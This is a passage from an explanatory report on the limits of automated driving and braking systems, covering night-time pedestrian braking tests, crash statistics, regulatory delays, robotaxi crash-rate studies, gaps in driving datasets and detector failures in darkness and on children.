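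Airbus had foreseen that the computers might lose reliable speed data, and had given the computers a fallback mode and the pilots a procedure. The automation therefore had no obvious gap of the kind found on Flight 72. The weak point, as with Boeing's assumption about MCAS, was expecting a surprised crew to choose the right procedure.

The BEA's sequence of causes starts with the blocked probes, followed by the pilot's inputs, the crew's failure to connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it, the other copilot's slow recognition of the climb, and the crew's failure to identify the stall. This sequence is consistent with poor practice as an underlying cause, but also with other explanations.

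Crew coordination was one factor in the accident. At 2:11:37 the copilot on the left took over the controls, and the other took them back almost immediately. Neither announced the change. Near the end, both were moving their sidesticks at the same time. Clearer communication might have prevented the accident, because the copilot on the left had noticed the climb and said so while there was still time to stop it.

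Display design can also contribute to accidents. In comparing Flight 447 with the 737 MAX crashes, the NTSB cites the French finding that a succession of failure messages did not help the Flight 447 crew diagnose the blocked probes or find the right procedure. Pilots also could not rely on the simulators of the time to prepare them for a stall warning that stopped as the stall got worse, however much they practiced.

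The captain's experience gives some reason to doubt that practice alone would have saved the flight. He had practised unreliable airspeed more than once and had stalled an A300 at 33,000 feet, apparently in a simulator, yet he did not recognise the stall. But the stall exercise dated from about 1990, and he entered the cockpit a minute and a half after the trouble began, when the speed readings were failing again and the stall warning had just stopped.

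## Track tests and crash statistics by light and weather

On a test track, engineers can change one condition and repeat the run, which gives them the comparison group that investigators of the 737 MAX crashes lacked. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, and the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring club, have done this with light. They drive production cars at a dummy by day and after dark, and record whether the car stops in time.

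The tests and statistics in this section cover *pedestrian automatic emergency braking*, which brakes when a car is about to hit someone and the driver has not reacted. It does much less than a self-driving system but, like one, has to recognise a person from camera or radar data. Enough cars have it that crash records can show how well it works on real roads.

### The same car by day and by night

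IIHS began rating these systems in 2019, at first only in daylight. In 2022 it added a night test, for which the light around the track must stay below 1 lux, about the light of a full moon. According to IIHS's *Front crash prevention*, the current programme has three scenarios. In the first, an adult dummy crosses the road in the dark as the car approaches at 12 or 25 mph. In the second, an adult dummy stands near the edge of the lane in the dark, facing away from the car, which approaches at 25 or 37 mph. In the third, a child dummy runs out from behind parked cars in daylight as the car approaches at 12 or 25 mph. IIHS repeats the night runs with low and high beams and awards points mostly for how much the car slows before reaching the dummy.

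IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) gives the first night ratings, for 23 cars, SUVs and pickups. In daylight tests, 19 of them had earned one of the top two ratings, but only 11 did at night. Four earned no credit because they slowed barely or not at all before hitting the dummy in several scenarios. Only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided the dummy in both night scenarios at every speed, with both low and high beams.

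AAA has tested only four models, but it publishes the result of every run, so its tests are easier to examine. In AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019), cars traveling at 20 mph in daylight hit an adult dummy crossing the road in 60% of runs and a child dummy darting out from between parked cars in 89%. None of the cars avoided or slowed for an adult dummy just after a right turn. At night, at 25 mph, the cars hit the dummy in all 16 runs without braking or giving a warning.

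In *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), AAA repeated the night test with newer versions of the same models and added daytime runs and runs with the dummy in high-visibility clothing. Each car approached the dummy at 25 mph, and at night it used low beams on a track without street lights. The test driver held the accelerator steady until the car gave a warning, then released it within half a second and did nothing else. The table shows how many times out of five each car avoided the dummy.

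| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility clothes | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All four (of 20) | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 |

The success rate at night rose from 0% in 2019 to 60%, still below the daytime rate of 90%. The Accord's runs show how darkness causes a collision. By day, the car gave its warning 17 to 18 metres from the dummy and braked at about 11 metres. At night, it failed to respond in two runs and started braking 6 to 10 metres away in the other three. A car travelling at 25 mph needs more than 6 metres to stop even with very hard braking, so in the run where the Accord braked latest, it hit the dummy at about 11 mph.

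The Tesla doesn't fit the pattern. By day, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, it gave a warning every time but never applied its emergency brakes. It slowed only because an electric car's motor resists when the driver lifts off the accelerator. AAA writes that this was enough to avoid an impact, but in two runs the car hit the dummy at about 16 mph. A driver who ignored the warning would presumably have done worse.

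Light has had much more attention than weather. IIHS ran its night tests on dry pavement, as did AAA in its 2025 tests. In 2021, AAA simulated rain by spraying water onto the windscreen in front of the camera, and the cars hit a stopped vehicle in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. Real rain also makes the road slippery and covers it with reflections. For glare, fog and dust, the main public evidence is still NHTSA's investigation of Tesla, which has no comparison group.

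### Too little light or too few night images?

Darkness is clearly responsible for these failures, but a data gap and a weak camera would produce the same result.

IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) describes trials of eight small SUVs in full darkness, run during the development of the night test. The Volkswagen Taos, which used only radar, did essentially as well in the dark as by day, as expected, since radar doesn't need light. It was also the worst of the eight by day. The other vehicles generally did worse in the dark than by day, so the problem probably lies in the camera-based part of the system.

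Better hardware did not reliably improve performance, though. Two vehicles with only cameras did about as well at night as three that combined a camera with radar. On low beams, the two worst performers had good headlights, while the Toyota C-HR beat all the others even when IIHS fitted it with poor ones.

In AAA's tests, the Camry warned of the dummy at about 22 metres both by day and by night, and avoided it in all 20 runs. Low beams on an unlit track therefore give at least one production system enough light to stop from 25 mph, so the Accord's failures at that speed don't reflect a physical limit that every car faces. They could come from a weaker camera, too few night images in training or a threshold that Honda set high to avoid false alarms. Nobody outside the company can say which, and the improvement since 2019 doesn't settle the question, because all four manufacturers had years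 to change both hardware and software.

Physical limits matter more at higher speeds because the car has to detect a person from further away. Three of the four vehicles with top night ratings in 2022 still hit the dummy in the 37 mph test, though they slowed substantially first. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* analyzed 5,894 track trials on 212 vehicles and found that warnings and braking came later at higher speeds. The analysis excluded trials in which the car did not brake.

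### Reflective clothing and flashing lights

Reflective clothing makes people easier for drivers to see at night. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested for IIHS whether it also helps a car's camera detect them. They used a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester at 25 mph. The dummy wore white clothes, black clothes, black clothes with reflective strips, or black trousers with a highly reflective jacket. The crossing was unlit or had one of two levels of street lighting.

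Zino (2025), in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*, reports that the CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of all runs and the CX-5 in 88%, while the Forester hit it only once. Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips. In IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the institute's president, David Harkey, called it "untenable" that protective clothing might make people harder for cars to recognise.

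AAA found something similar with another Honda, the Accord, which responded to the dummy in three of five night runs with ordinary clothes and in none with high-visibility clothes. Even if the clothing made no difference, the chance that all three responses would come in the runs with ordinary clothes is about one in twelve. The IIHS result for the CR-V makes chance a less likely explanation. But the Malibu did better at night when the dummy wore high-visibility clothes, so the effect depends on the system.

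The Accord avoided the dummy in high-visibility clothes every time by day, so fluorescent colour alone did not prevent detection. The problem probably arises when headlights hit the reflective material, which sends the light straight back towards the car. In the camera image, a person might then appear as a few bright bands with little visible body between them. This would be a data gap if the training data contained few such images, but a camera limit if glare washed out the rest of the image. Retraining with such images would show which explanation is right, but nobody has published that experiment for these cars.

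*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams, Biton and colleagues, 2025) found that flashing emergency lights could make an object detector intermittently fail to report a car. A detector gives each object a confidence score and reports only those that score above a threshold. The lights could make the car's score rise and fall, sometimes below the threshold. The study covered seven commercial driver-assistance systems, four widely used object detectors and 14 light patterns.

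This might explain the Autopilot crashes at emergency scenes, but that is a guess, because a system that loses an object in some frames could still brake by using its detections from earlier frames.

### Crash records on lit and unlit roads

Track results might not carry over to traffic, because a test dummy moves predictably and nothing else is happening around it. In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, Cicchino (2022) looked at nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes involving 2017–2020 models. Pedestrian braking was optional on these models, so she could compare vehicles of the same model with and without it. She adjusted for headlight quality and for drivers' age and gender.

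She used two methods. The first compared pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle per year, and the rate was 27% lower for vehicles with the system. The second compared each group's pedestrian crashes with its crashes of a type that the system could not affect, so she did not need to know how many miles each group drove in the dark. If, for example, both groups had 30 pedestrian crashes for every 100 crashes of the other type on unlit roads, the system would have made no difference there, even if one group drove twice as many miles.

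Police records had enough detail on lighting, speed limit and vehicle movement for nearly 650 of the crashes:

| Condition | Reduction in the odds of a pedestrian crash |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial light | 33% |
| Night, unlit road | No difference |
| Speed limit up to 25 mph | 32% |
| Speed limit 30–35 mph | 34% |
| Speed limit 50 mph or higher | No reduction |
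| Vehicle turning | No reduction |

The finding for unlit roads comes from only part of those 650 crashes, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. Darkness may also not be the only reason for the finding, because unlit roads often have high speed limits, and the system showed no benefit on fast roads either. But the track tests kept the speed the same by day and night, and most cars still did worse in the dark, which suggests that speed is not the whole explanation. The crash records also make it less likely that the track results come from something odd about the dummies.

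Averages over all pedestrian crashes understate how much darkness matters for deaths. In 2020, about 14% of US pedestrian crashes, but 36% of fatal ones, happened on unlit roads in the dark. If pedestrian braking prevents none of these crashes and 32% of all others, it prevents 0.86 × 32%, or about 28%, of all pedestrian crashes, which is close to the 27% that Cicchino measured. For fatal crashes, the same calculation gives 0.64 × 32%, or about 20%. That is probably too high, because the calculation ignores the lack of benefit on fast roads.

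Of the 12 vehicles that earned a basic rating or no credit in the first night test, eight had one of the top two ratings by day. Daylight tests alone, however often repeated, would not have revealed these eight vehicles' weaker performance at night. IIHS had in effect left a gap in its own testing. It noticed the gap because it also studied crash records, and then developed the night test.

Manufacturers pay attention to what IIHS tests. When IIHS made good pedestrian braking a condition of its safety awards, the feature was available on three in five of the vehicles it tested. Two years later, it was available on nearly nine in ten new models. While IIHS tested only in daylight, a manufacturer could win an award without improving how its system worked at night. In 2023, IIHS began requiring a good night rating for its highest award. It still tests the child scenario only by day, because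 few child pedestrians die at night.

### The US rule on braking at night

Almost every new car in the US now has automatic braking. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have completed a voluntary commitment to put it on nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. But a car with the equipment can still hit a pedestrian at night, as the Malibu did in four of five runs, so regulators also need to set a performance standard.

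NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 in May 2024. It requires automatic braking systems to detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness and to brake for them at up to 45 mph. The original deadline for large manufacturers was 1 September 2029. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that further regulatory action, litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration have since left manufacturers unsure when the rule will apply and in what form.

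On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. Despite that headline, the extension is still a proposal.

CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency justified the extension by citing preliminary tests of 2025 models, in which systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. Land Line's *NHTSA* quotes the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, as saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency worries that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles, and so unable to sell them.

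Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. They can cite the Pathfinder, which passed every part of the IIHS night test in 2022, and the Camry, which got a perfect score from AAA. But those tests went only up to 37 and 25 mph respectively, so they don't show that cars can meet a standard that goes up to 45 mph. The stronger argument against the delay is that night performance rose from zero to 60% in six years while independent organisations were publishing tests of it, and a later deadline reduces the pressure to keep improving.

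NHTSA has also delayed adding pedestrian braking to its consumer car ratings, a weaker form of pressure on manufacturers. It had planned the change for the 2026 model year, but Shepardson (2025) reports that manufacturers asked for and got a one-year delay, complaining that the agency had not published some of the test procedures.

### Driverless cars at dawn, at dusk and in turns

Nobody outside the companies runs comparable track tests of robotaxis, so the evidence on how light affects them comes from crash records. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents*, gathered records of 2,100 crashes involving vehicles with automated driving systems or driver assistance, and 35,113 involving human-driven vehicles. They matched crashes that happened in similar circumstances and looked for features that were more common in one group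 than the other.

The results favoured automated driving systems in most of the situations studied. The exceptions were dawn and dusk, with an odds ratio of 5.25, and turning, with an odds ratio of 1.98. In the paper's interpretation, automated systems crashed 5.25 and 1.98 times as often as human drivers in those conditions.

The study's design doesn't support that interpretation, because it includes only crashes and doesn't count miles driven. Suppose that, over the same mileage, human drivers have 100 crashes in daylight and 10 at dusk, while robotaxis have 10 in daylight and 5 at dusk. The odds ratio for dusk is (5 ÷ 10) ÷ (10 ÷ 100) = 5, even though the robotaxis are safer in both conditions. The ratio is high because their advantage is smaller at dusk. A high ratio could also come from a fleet that does a larger share of its driving at dusk than private cars do.

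Few of the automated vehicles' crashes happened at dawn or dusk, so a handful more or fewer would change the ratio considerably. Reporting also differs, since companies have to report minor contacts that human drivers would never mention to the police.

The study is a reason to look more closely at low light, but it is weak evidence of a gap in training, design or testing. Low sun can dazzle a camera, but most robotaxis also carry lidar, which supplies its own light. Traffic is also heavy at dusk in many cities, and in some crashes another driver hits the robotaxi.

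### Safer on average, with the same mistake repeated

Studies of Waymo's cars do measure crashes per mile. Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type*, compared 56.7 million miles of driving by the company's driverless cars with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. They had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury, with a confidence interval from 39% to 99%, which is wide because such crashes are rare. Waymo's own later count, covering 127 million miles to September 2025, showed about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes.

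Waymo employees wrote the study, but it was peer-reviewed and uses public crash reports. Differences this large would be hard to produce by choosing a favorable benchmark. The intersection result also makes it unlikely that Waymo's cars are worse than humans at turning overall, despite the odds ratio in the earlier study. The study groups crashes by type, not by light, so it can't answer the question about dusk.

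These figures are consistent with Waymo's five recalls, because a robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus or drives into a closed lane does not add to the injury rate unless it hits someone. The study covers driving on ordinary streets up to January 2025, before Waymo offered freeway rides, so it could not have revealed a problem with closed freeway lanes.

Even when a rare situation causes injuries, it hardly affects the average. Suppose human drivers have 1,000 injury crashes over some distance, five of them in closed lanes. Over the same distance, a robotaxi fleet has 20 crashes in closed lanes, four times as many, but 80% fewer of every other kind, or 199. Its total is 219, which is 78% below the human figure. If it had matched human drivers in closed lanes, its total would have been 204, or 80% below. The fourfold increase in danger to road workers therefore changes the overall reduction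 by less than two percentage points, well within the uncertainty of most such studies.

A fleet can repeat one mistake, as Waymo's cars did in closed lanes, and still have a much lower average crash rate than human drivers. That average is the right figure for someone deciding whether to ride in a robotaxi, but it doesn't measure the risk to a road worker in a closed lane.

Deaths are harder still to assess. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.25 per 100 million miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would be expected to have about 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles. It would have none at all about half the time. Over 200 million miles the expected number is 2.5, and the chance of none falls to about 8%. (City streets have a different death rate from the national average, so these are rough figures.)

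That calculation covers deaths of every kind. If one situation accounts for one road death in a hundred, human drivers would cause an average of 0.025 such deaths in 200 million miles. A fleet ten times as dangerous in that situation would average 0.25 over the same distance, and would still have a 78% chance of causing none.

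## What driving datasets contain and leave out

Crash counts are of little use for studying situations this rare, but anyone can count how often a situation appears in a public driving dataset. Companies also train their cars on private recordings, which may include situations missing from the public data.

### Forty minutes of night driving

KITTI, released in 2012, contains driving in and around Karlsruhe in Germany. Cityscapes followed in 2016 with street scenes from 50 cities, most of them German. Both contain only daytime driving, and the Cityscapes team deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow. These limits were reasonable when researchers were still working out how to detect cars in clear images, but a model trained only on these datasets gets no examples of dark or snowy streets.

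nuScenes, published in 2020, covers Boston and Singapore and includes some night driving. About 88% of its scenes take place by day, according to Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, put its total length at 5.6 hours, which leaves about 40 minutes of driving in the dark.

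nuScenes has 40 minutes of night driving, which is 12% of the dataset. Even if that matched the share of driving that people do at night, 40 minutes is too little to show many people on unlit roads, where pedestrian crashes are especially likely to be fatal. The dataset also has no driving above about 60 km/h, so a model trained only on it would have no examples of driving at full motorway speed.

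These old recordings still matter because researchers keep using them. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (Yoo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that research relies overwhelmingly on KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, which together cover a few cities in the United States, Germany and Singapore.

Newer datasets are larger. CoVLA has 83 hours of driving from Tokyo, and NVIDIA has released about 1,700 hours from 25 countries in Europe and North America. Three others, published in 2025 and 2026, focus on rare events. The table compares them with nuScenes.

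| Dataset | Recorded in | Length | Light and weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes (2020) | Boston, Singapore | 5.6 hours | About 88% by day |
| WOD-E2E, from Waymo (2025) | 12 US cities | 22.3 hours | No separate category for night or weather |
| KITScenes LongTail (2026) | Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim, Black Forest | 2.5 hours | Includes night, heavy rain and snow on purpose |
| nuReasoning (2026) | Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles, Boston | 105 hours | One category combines night, fog, heavy rain, glare and blocked views |

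The two American datasets group their clips mainly by what happens in them. This is useful for studying decisions, but a developer who breaks down a model's results by Waymo's categories could not tell whether the model does badly at night. Nor could a developer using nuReasoning's categories tell whether it does badly in fog, because the category for poor visibility also includes tunnels and strong shadows.

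### Four ways to find a rare event

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 clips that Waymo found by searching its own driving logs. Each clip lasts 20 seconds and has images from eight cameras around the car. (The paper gives the total as about 12 hours, but clips of that number and length add up to 22.3 hours.) Most clips come from three cities. Some cities appear only in the test set, so that researchers can check how a model performs in an unfamiliar place.

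Waymo's software had already labelled the logs with objects, their movements and the road layout. The team wrote rules that searched these labels for particular situations, such as a cyclist losing control, an animal on the road or a car door opening in a narrow street. It also had Gemini, Google's language model, search for unusual objects. It sorted the clips into 11 categories:

- construction
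- intersections
- pedestrians
- cyclists
- manoeuvres on roads with several lanes
- manoeuvres on single-lane roads
- vehicles cutting in
- debris and other foreign objects
- special vehicles, such as fire engines
- a "spotlight" group of specially chosen scenes
- others

To measure how rare these situations are, the team applied its search to 6,391,012 miles of recent driving. The automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of that, which left roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03% of the original distance.

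The 0.03% is the share of driving that passed this filter, not a measured rate of dangerous events. Some of the rules describe fairly ordinary driving, such as merging on a freeway. The search also relied on labels from Waymo's own software, so if the software failed to detect an object, a rule looking for that object would probably miss it too. Reviewers could discard clips that did not belong, but they never saw the clips the search had missed.

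Xu and colleagues also had Gemini rate the rarity of scenes in several datasets from 0 to 100, and those from Waymo's scored highest. This supports their claim that Waymo's dataset is unusual, but the scores are only a language model's estimates, based on front-camera images and a prompt the team wrote.

KITScenes LongTail defines rarity more explicitly. Wagner and colleagues recorded in south-west Germany for two years from late 2023, choosing routes with many construction zones and intersections, and published 1,000 nine-second clips. They picked some events by hand, including accidents, road closures and a climate protest. For the rest, they ranked the conditions in nuScenes from most to least common, added up the shares until they reached 80%, and counted anything further down the ranking as rare.

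Daytime scenes make up 88% of nuScenes, so the method counted night driving as rare. Going straight and ordinary turns make up about 90% of the dataset's manoeuvres, so it also counted overtaking and changing lanes as rare. But driving home in the dark is routine in a German winter. The method is useful for finding and filling gaps in nuScenes, but it can't show how often a situation occurs on real roads.

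nuReasoning defines a rare event partly by how the car responds. Huang and colleagues started with logs from the robotaxi developer Motional, whose engineers had already filtered them, and selected clips in these steps:

1. They cut the logs into more than 100,000 clips of 30 seconds.
2. Gemini 3.1 Pro examined one front-camera image per second. It described the scene and the car's behaviour, listed anything unusual and judged whether that had affected the car.
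3. It scored each clip from 1 for normal driving to 10 for extremely rare and dangerous events. To score 5 or more, something unusual had to make the car change its behaviour, for example by braking or changing lanes.
4. Human experts checked the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 81.72% of them.
5. The experts marked the moment when the car had to make a decision, and the team kept the ten seconds before and after it.

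This produced 20,000 clips. The experts agreed with the model 81.72% of the time about the clips it had selected. They did not check the clips it rejected, so this figure does not measure how many of those were good.

The emphasis on the car's response filters out thousands of clips in which something odd stands harmlessly beside the road, but it can also exclude the most serious mistakes. If a car drives past a stopped school bus without slowing down, the bus has not changed the car's behaviour, so the clip might well score too low for an expert to see it.

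The fourth method uses word counts. For *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers merged written descriptions from 15 sources and had a language model extract the things mentioned in them. They gave each thing *e* a rarity score of

r(e) = log[(N + α) ÷ (nₑ + α)]

where N is the number of images, nₑ is the number that contain *e*, and α is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

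If 180,000 of 200,000 images contain a car and 20 contain geese, then ignoring α and using natural logarithms, a car scores log(200,000 ÷ 180,000), or about 0.1, and geese score log(10,000), or about 9.2. An image's score is the sum of the scores of its contents, adjusted so that a long list of common objects does not make it look rare. Mao and colleagues took the highest-scoring 1.25%, about 2,500 images, and people narrowed these down to 1,000. The rarest groups of objects in the descriptions were animals and specialised vehicles, and the rare individual terms included "police officer", "ship" and "geese".

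The method works well for rare objects but less well for rare combinations of common objects. A worker holding a stop sign, as in Koopman's example, could score low because people, poles and stop signs are all common. The score also depends on what the descriptions mention, so kerbs will look rare if the writers seldom mention them.

### What the recordings miss

Even a careful search of driving recordings can find only events that the cars encountered. Yoo and colleagues point out that companies collect data where they choose to operate, based on regulation, safety and where they expect to make money. Waymo, for example, served only 11 US metropolitan areas or regions in May 2026.

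Safety restrictions can narrow the data further. After its robotaxis drove into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes, Waymo suspended freeway rides and kept the cars out of places and weather where flooding was likely. These restrictions stop the driverless fleet from recording more of the situations it handled badly. Waymo can still record them using cars with human drivers, and its published clips come from both automated and manual driving.

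Recordings also contain few collisions. When a safety driver brakes for a pedestrian the software missed, the log shows a car stopping for a pedestrian. Engineers can replay the recording to see what the software would have done, but they have no recording of the collision the driver prevented or of what the car should do after one. Cruise's robotaxi failed after a collision, when it pulled over with a woman underneath.

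Researchers had to add bad outcomes to the rare-event datasets themselves. Wagner and colleagues hand-drew paths in which the car leaves the road or crashes, and used them to recognise bad plans. Waymo used a model to propose up to 64 paths for each critical moment. From a smaller selection, people chose three to be scored, at least one of which had to be acceptable. Huang and colleagues used a language model to judge what might have happened if the car had acted differently, and human experts checked its answers. All of these judgements are about events that did not happen. In nuReasoning, only 0.4% of clips, or about 80, score 9 or 10, the range that includes imminent collisions.

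Labelling adds another bias. A developer who pays people to draw boxes around objects in randomly chosen images will get many boxes around cars. At the invented rate above, the labellers would have to look through 10,000 images to find one with geese. Some rare things are also hard to box. Xu and colleagues give the example of a flock of birds, which has no clear outline. Their dataset has no object labels, so anyone who wants to train a detector on its rare objects must label them first.

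More detailed labels are even scarcer. According to Huang and colleagues, NVIDIA's 1,700 hours of public recordings had labels explaining the driving decision at only 2,077 moments in October 2026. A situation can therefore appear in the recordings but not in the examples that a model learns from.

### Data that few people use

Yoo and colleagues argue in their October 2026 paper that public datasets already cover many of the missing conditions. They found 647 papers published between 2012 and 2026 that introduced new recordings of real driving. The recordings came from a few countries in 2019 and from nearly 50 by 2025. The recordings include *Seeing Through Fog*, made in bad weather in Northern Europe, and METEOR, which covers dense, irregular traffic in India.

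Few researchers seem to use most of these datasets. A small number of them receive the great majority of citations, while hundreds receive few or none. Yoo and colleagues give four practical reasons:

- Researchers struggle to find a suitable dataset, because details such as weather and sensors are scattered across papers and websites.
- Many datasets are small or have only coarse labels.
- Download links break and software stops working after students graduate or grants end.
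- Each dataset has its own file formats and labelling rules, so researchers must write new code before they can use it.

Career incentives make this worse, because researchers can publish more easily if they report results on a well-known benchmark.

Citations are an imperfect measure of use, as the paper acknowledges. A company could test its software on a dataset of foggy scenes without telling anyone, and older datasets have had more time to collect citations. The evidence that the neglected datasets would be useful is also limited, mainly to a few images on which recent models made visible mistakes. The paper does not measure how often such mistakes occurred.

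Large companies may eventually provide the missing variety themselves, and NVIDIA's release is a step in that direction. Yoo and colleagues doubt that this will be enough, since a robotaxi company has little reason to record rural roads in Southeast Asia. That is a serious problem for their goal of cars that can drive anywhere, but a robotaxi that works only in Phoenix doesn't need data on Indian traffic. Fog matters more widely, because drivers meet it in many of the places where companies already sell driver assistance.

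### What companies have disclosed

Public datasets are a small, carefully chosen part of the data companies own. The driving in Waymo's 0.03% study would take about 320,000 hours at an assumed average of 20 mph, more than 50,000 times the length of nuScenes. Xu and colleagues describe this driving only as "a recent set of driving logs" and do not claim that Waymo trained its robotaxis on all of it. They replaced the city names with letters, citing confidentiality.

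Motional has disclosed a little about its logs through nuReasoning. Even after its engineers filtered the logs, 44.3% of the situation labels that Gemini assigned to the candidate clips were for normal driving. Work zones make up a large share of the final dataset, partly because Motional's cars often encountered them. Both companies have published some information about how common certain situations are in their logs, but this is not a list of what their cars were trained on.

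Waymo's search rules cover road closures for construction, flooded roads and uniformed people directing traffic. Xu and colleagues published the rules in October 2025, months before the incidents that led to Waymo's 2026 recalls over similar situations involving floodwater, freeway closures and police hand signals. Waymo therefore already knew about these kinds of situation and was looking for examples of them in its logs.

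So Waymo had probably thought of them, but its data may still have had a gap. The rules do not show how many examples the company found or whether it used them to train its robotaxis. In the published dataset, freeway clips are most prominent among the clips of vehicles cutting in, so examples of closed freeway lanes may still have been scarce.

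## Experiments on driving models outside their training data

Researchers can test public models to measure how much harm a gap in the training data does. They usually change the scene shown to a trained model, which takes less computing than retraining the model with and without examples of a situation. This can show that the change caused a failure, but not that more training examples would have prevented it.

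### Detectors after dark

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 photographs of European and American streets. On average, the detectors missed 19% of adults by day and 38% at night.

Four of the detectors look for objects of all kinds, and four look only for pedestrians. The two groups coped very differently with the dark:

| Detectors | Adults missed by day | Adults missed at night |
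|---|---|---|
| Four general detectors | 5–13% | 7–19% |
| Four pedestrian-only detectors | 27–35% | 50–73% |

All eight detectors worked from the same photographs. Cascade R-CNN, a general detector, found 93% of the adults at night, so the people were still visible in most of the night images. A weak camera therefore can't explain why the pedestrian-only detectors missed more than half of those adults.

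A gap in training data might explain why the pedestrian-only detectors did worse than the general ones on night photographs. Researchers usually evaluate the pedestrian-only detectors on CityPersons, which contains only daytime images. If developers also trained them on it, the night photographs were unlike their training images. But Li and colleagues used models that were already trained and do not list each one's training data. Three of the four general detectors also use a larger network, which may account for part of their advantage. The study also did not count false alarms, so detectors were not penalized for marking objects such as lamp posts as pedestrians.

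A change of place also made detection worse. CSP, one of the pedestrian-only detectors, missed 29% of adults across all daytime photographs. In daytime photographs from BDD100K, an American dataset, it missed 56% of people with light skin and 60% of people with dark skin. At night it missed 92% of both groups. Rain raised the average miss rate for adults from 18% to 29%, almost entirely because the pedestrian-only detectors did worse.

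### Adults and children

All eight detectors missed children more often than adults. On average they missed 44% of the children and 24% of the adults, and at night they missed 63% of the children. Judging by the percentages, the night photographs included only about 70 children, so the night figure is imprecise. The overall difference is more reliable, because it was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

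Children may have been scarce in the training data. They were only 3% of the people whose age the researchers labelled, and an earlier study, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), had about 40 children among 589 labelled people. Li and colleagues checked whether this imbalance explained their result by discarding up to 80% of the adults, and the difference remained. But they discarded adults from the test images, which did not change the data the detectors had learned from.

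The study attributes the detectors' higher miss rate for children to size. Children take up fewer pixels, and the pedestrians that the detectors missed also tended to be small in the image. One way to test this explanation would be to compare children with adults of the same height in pixels, but the study compares only the overall spread of sizes. If the detectors still missed more of the children at the same height, size could not be the whole reason.

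A small figure in the image is often a distant adult, but it can also be a nearby child. Whatever the cause of the error, a car that mistakes the child for a distant adult may brake too late.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

*Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) tested image classifiers on familiar objects in strange positions. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the method could rotate an object freely in three dimensions and used the network's internal numbers to search for a pose that made the network fail. Most photographs of motorcycles show them upright. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, cites the study for the example of a motorcycle lying on the ground after an accident, which a car's software may not recognise.

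A deliberate search for poses that cause errors can show that they exist, but it doesn't measure how often a car would encounter one. The experiment is still useful because the object stays the same, so the object's rarity can't explain the errors.

People also appear in many poses, and other objects hide parts of them. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on photographs labelled with the positions of people's joints. Hiding joints in the lower body reduced detection more than hiding those in the upper body or head. This matters because parked cars hide people's legs. Cascade R-CNN again had the lowest miss rate, and also the smallest differences between poses.

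Cummings doubts that more examples can fix this kind of failure. Each new sensor and each new condition needs its own data, and she compares the work to plugging holes in a dyke. A person who sees a stop sign half covered by leaves uses expectation to fill in the rest, and she argued that learned systems cannot do this. Some recent results on simulated stop signs contradict her on that example.

### Copying drivers who stay in their lane

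A detector's mistake does not change the next photograph. A planning model's mistake does change the next scene, because its steering moves the car.

Suppose a company records human drivers who stay within 20 cm of the centre of the lane, and trains a model to copy them. The model makes a small steering error, and after a few seconds the car is 40 cm off centre. None of the recorded drivers was ever that far out, so the model has no example of steering back from there. Its next command may take the car further out, where the recordings help even less. Training on more careful drivers makes this worse, because they drift less and so provide fewer examples of recovery.

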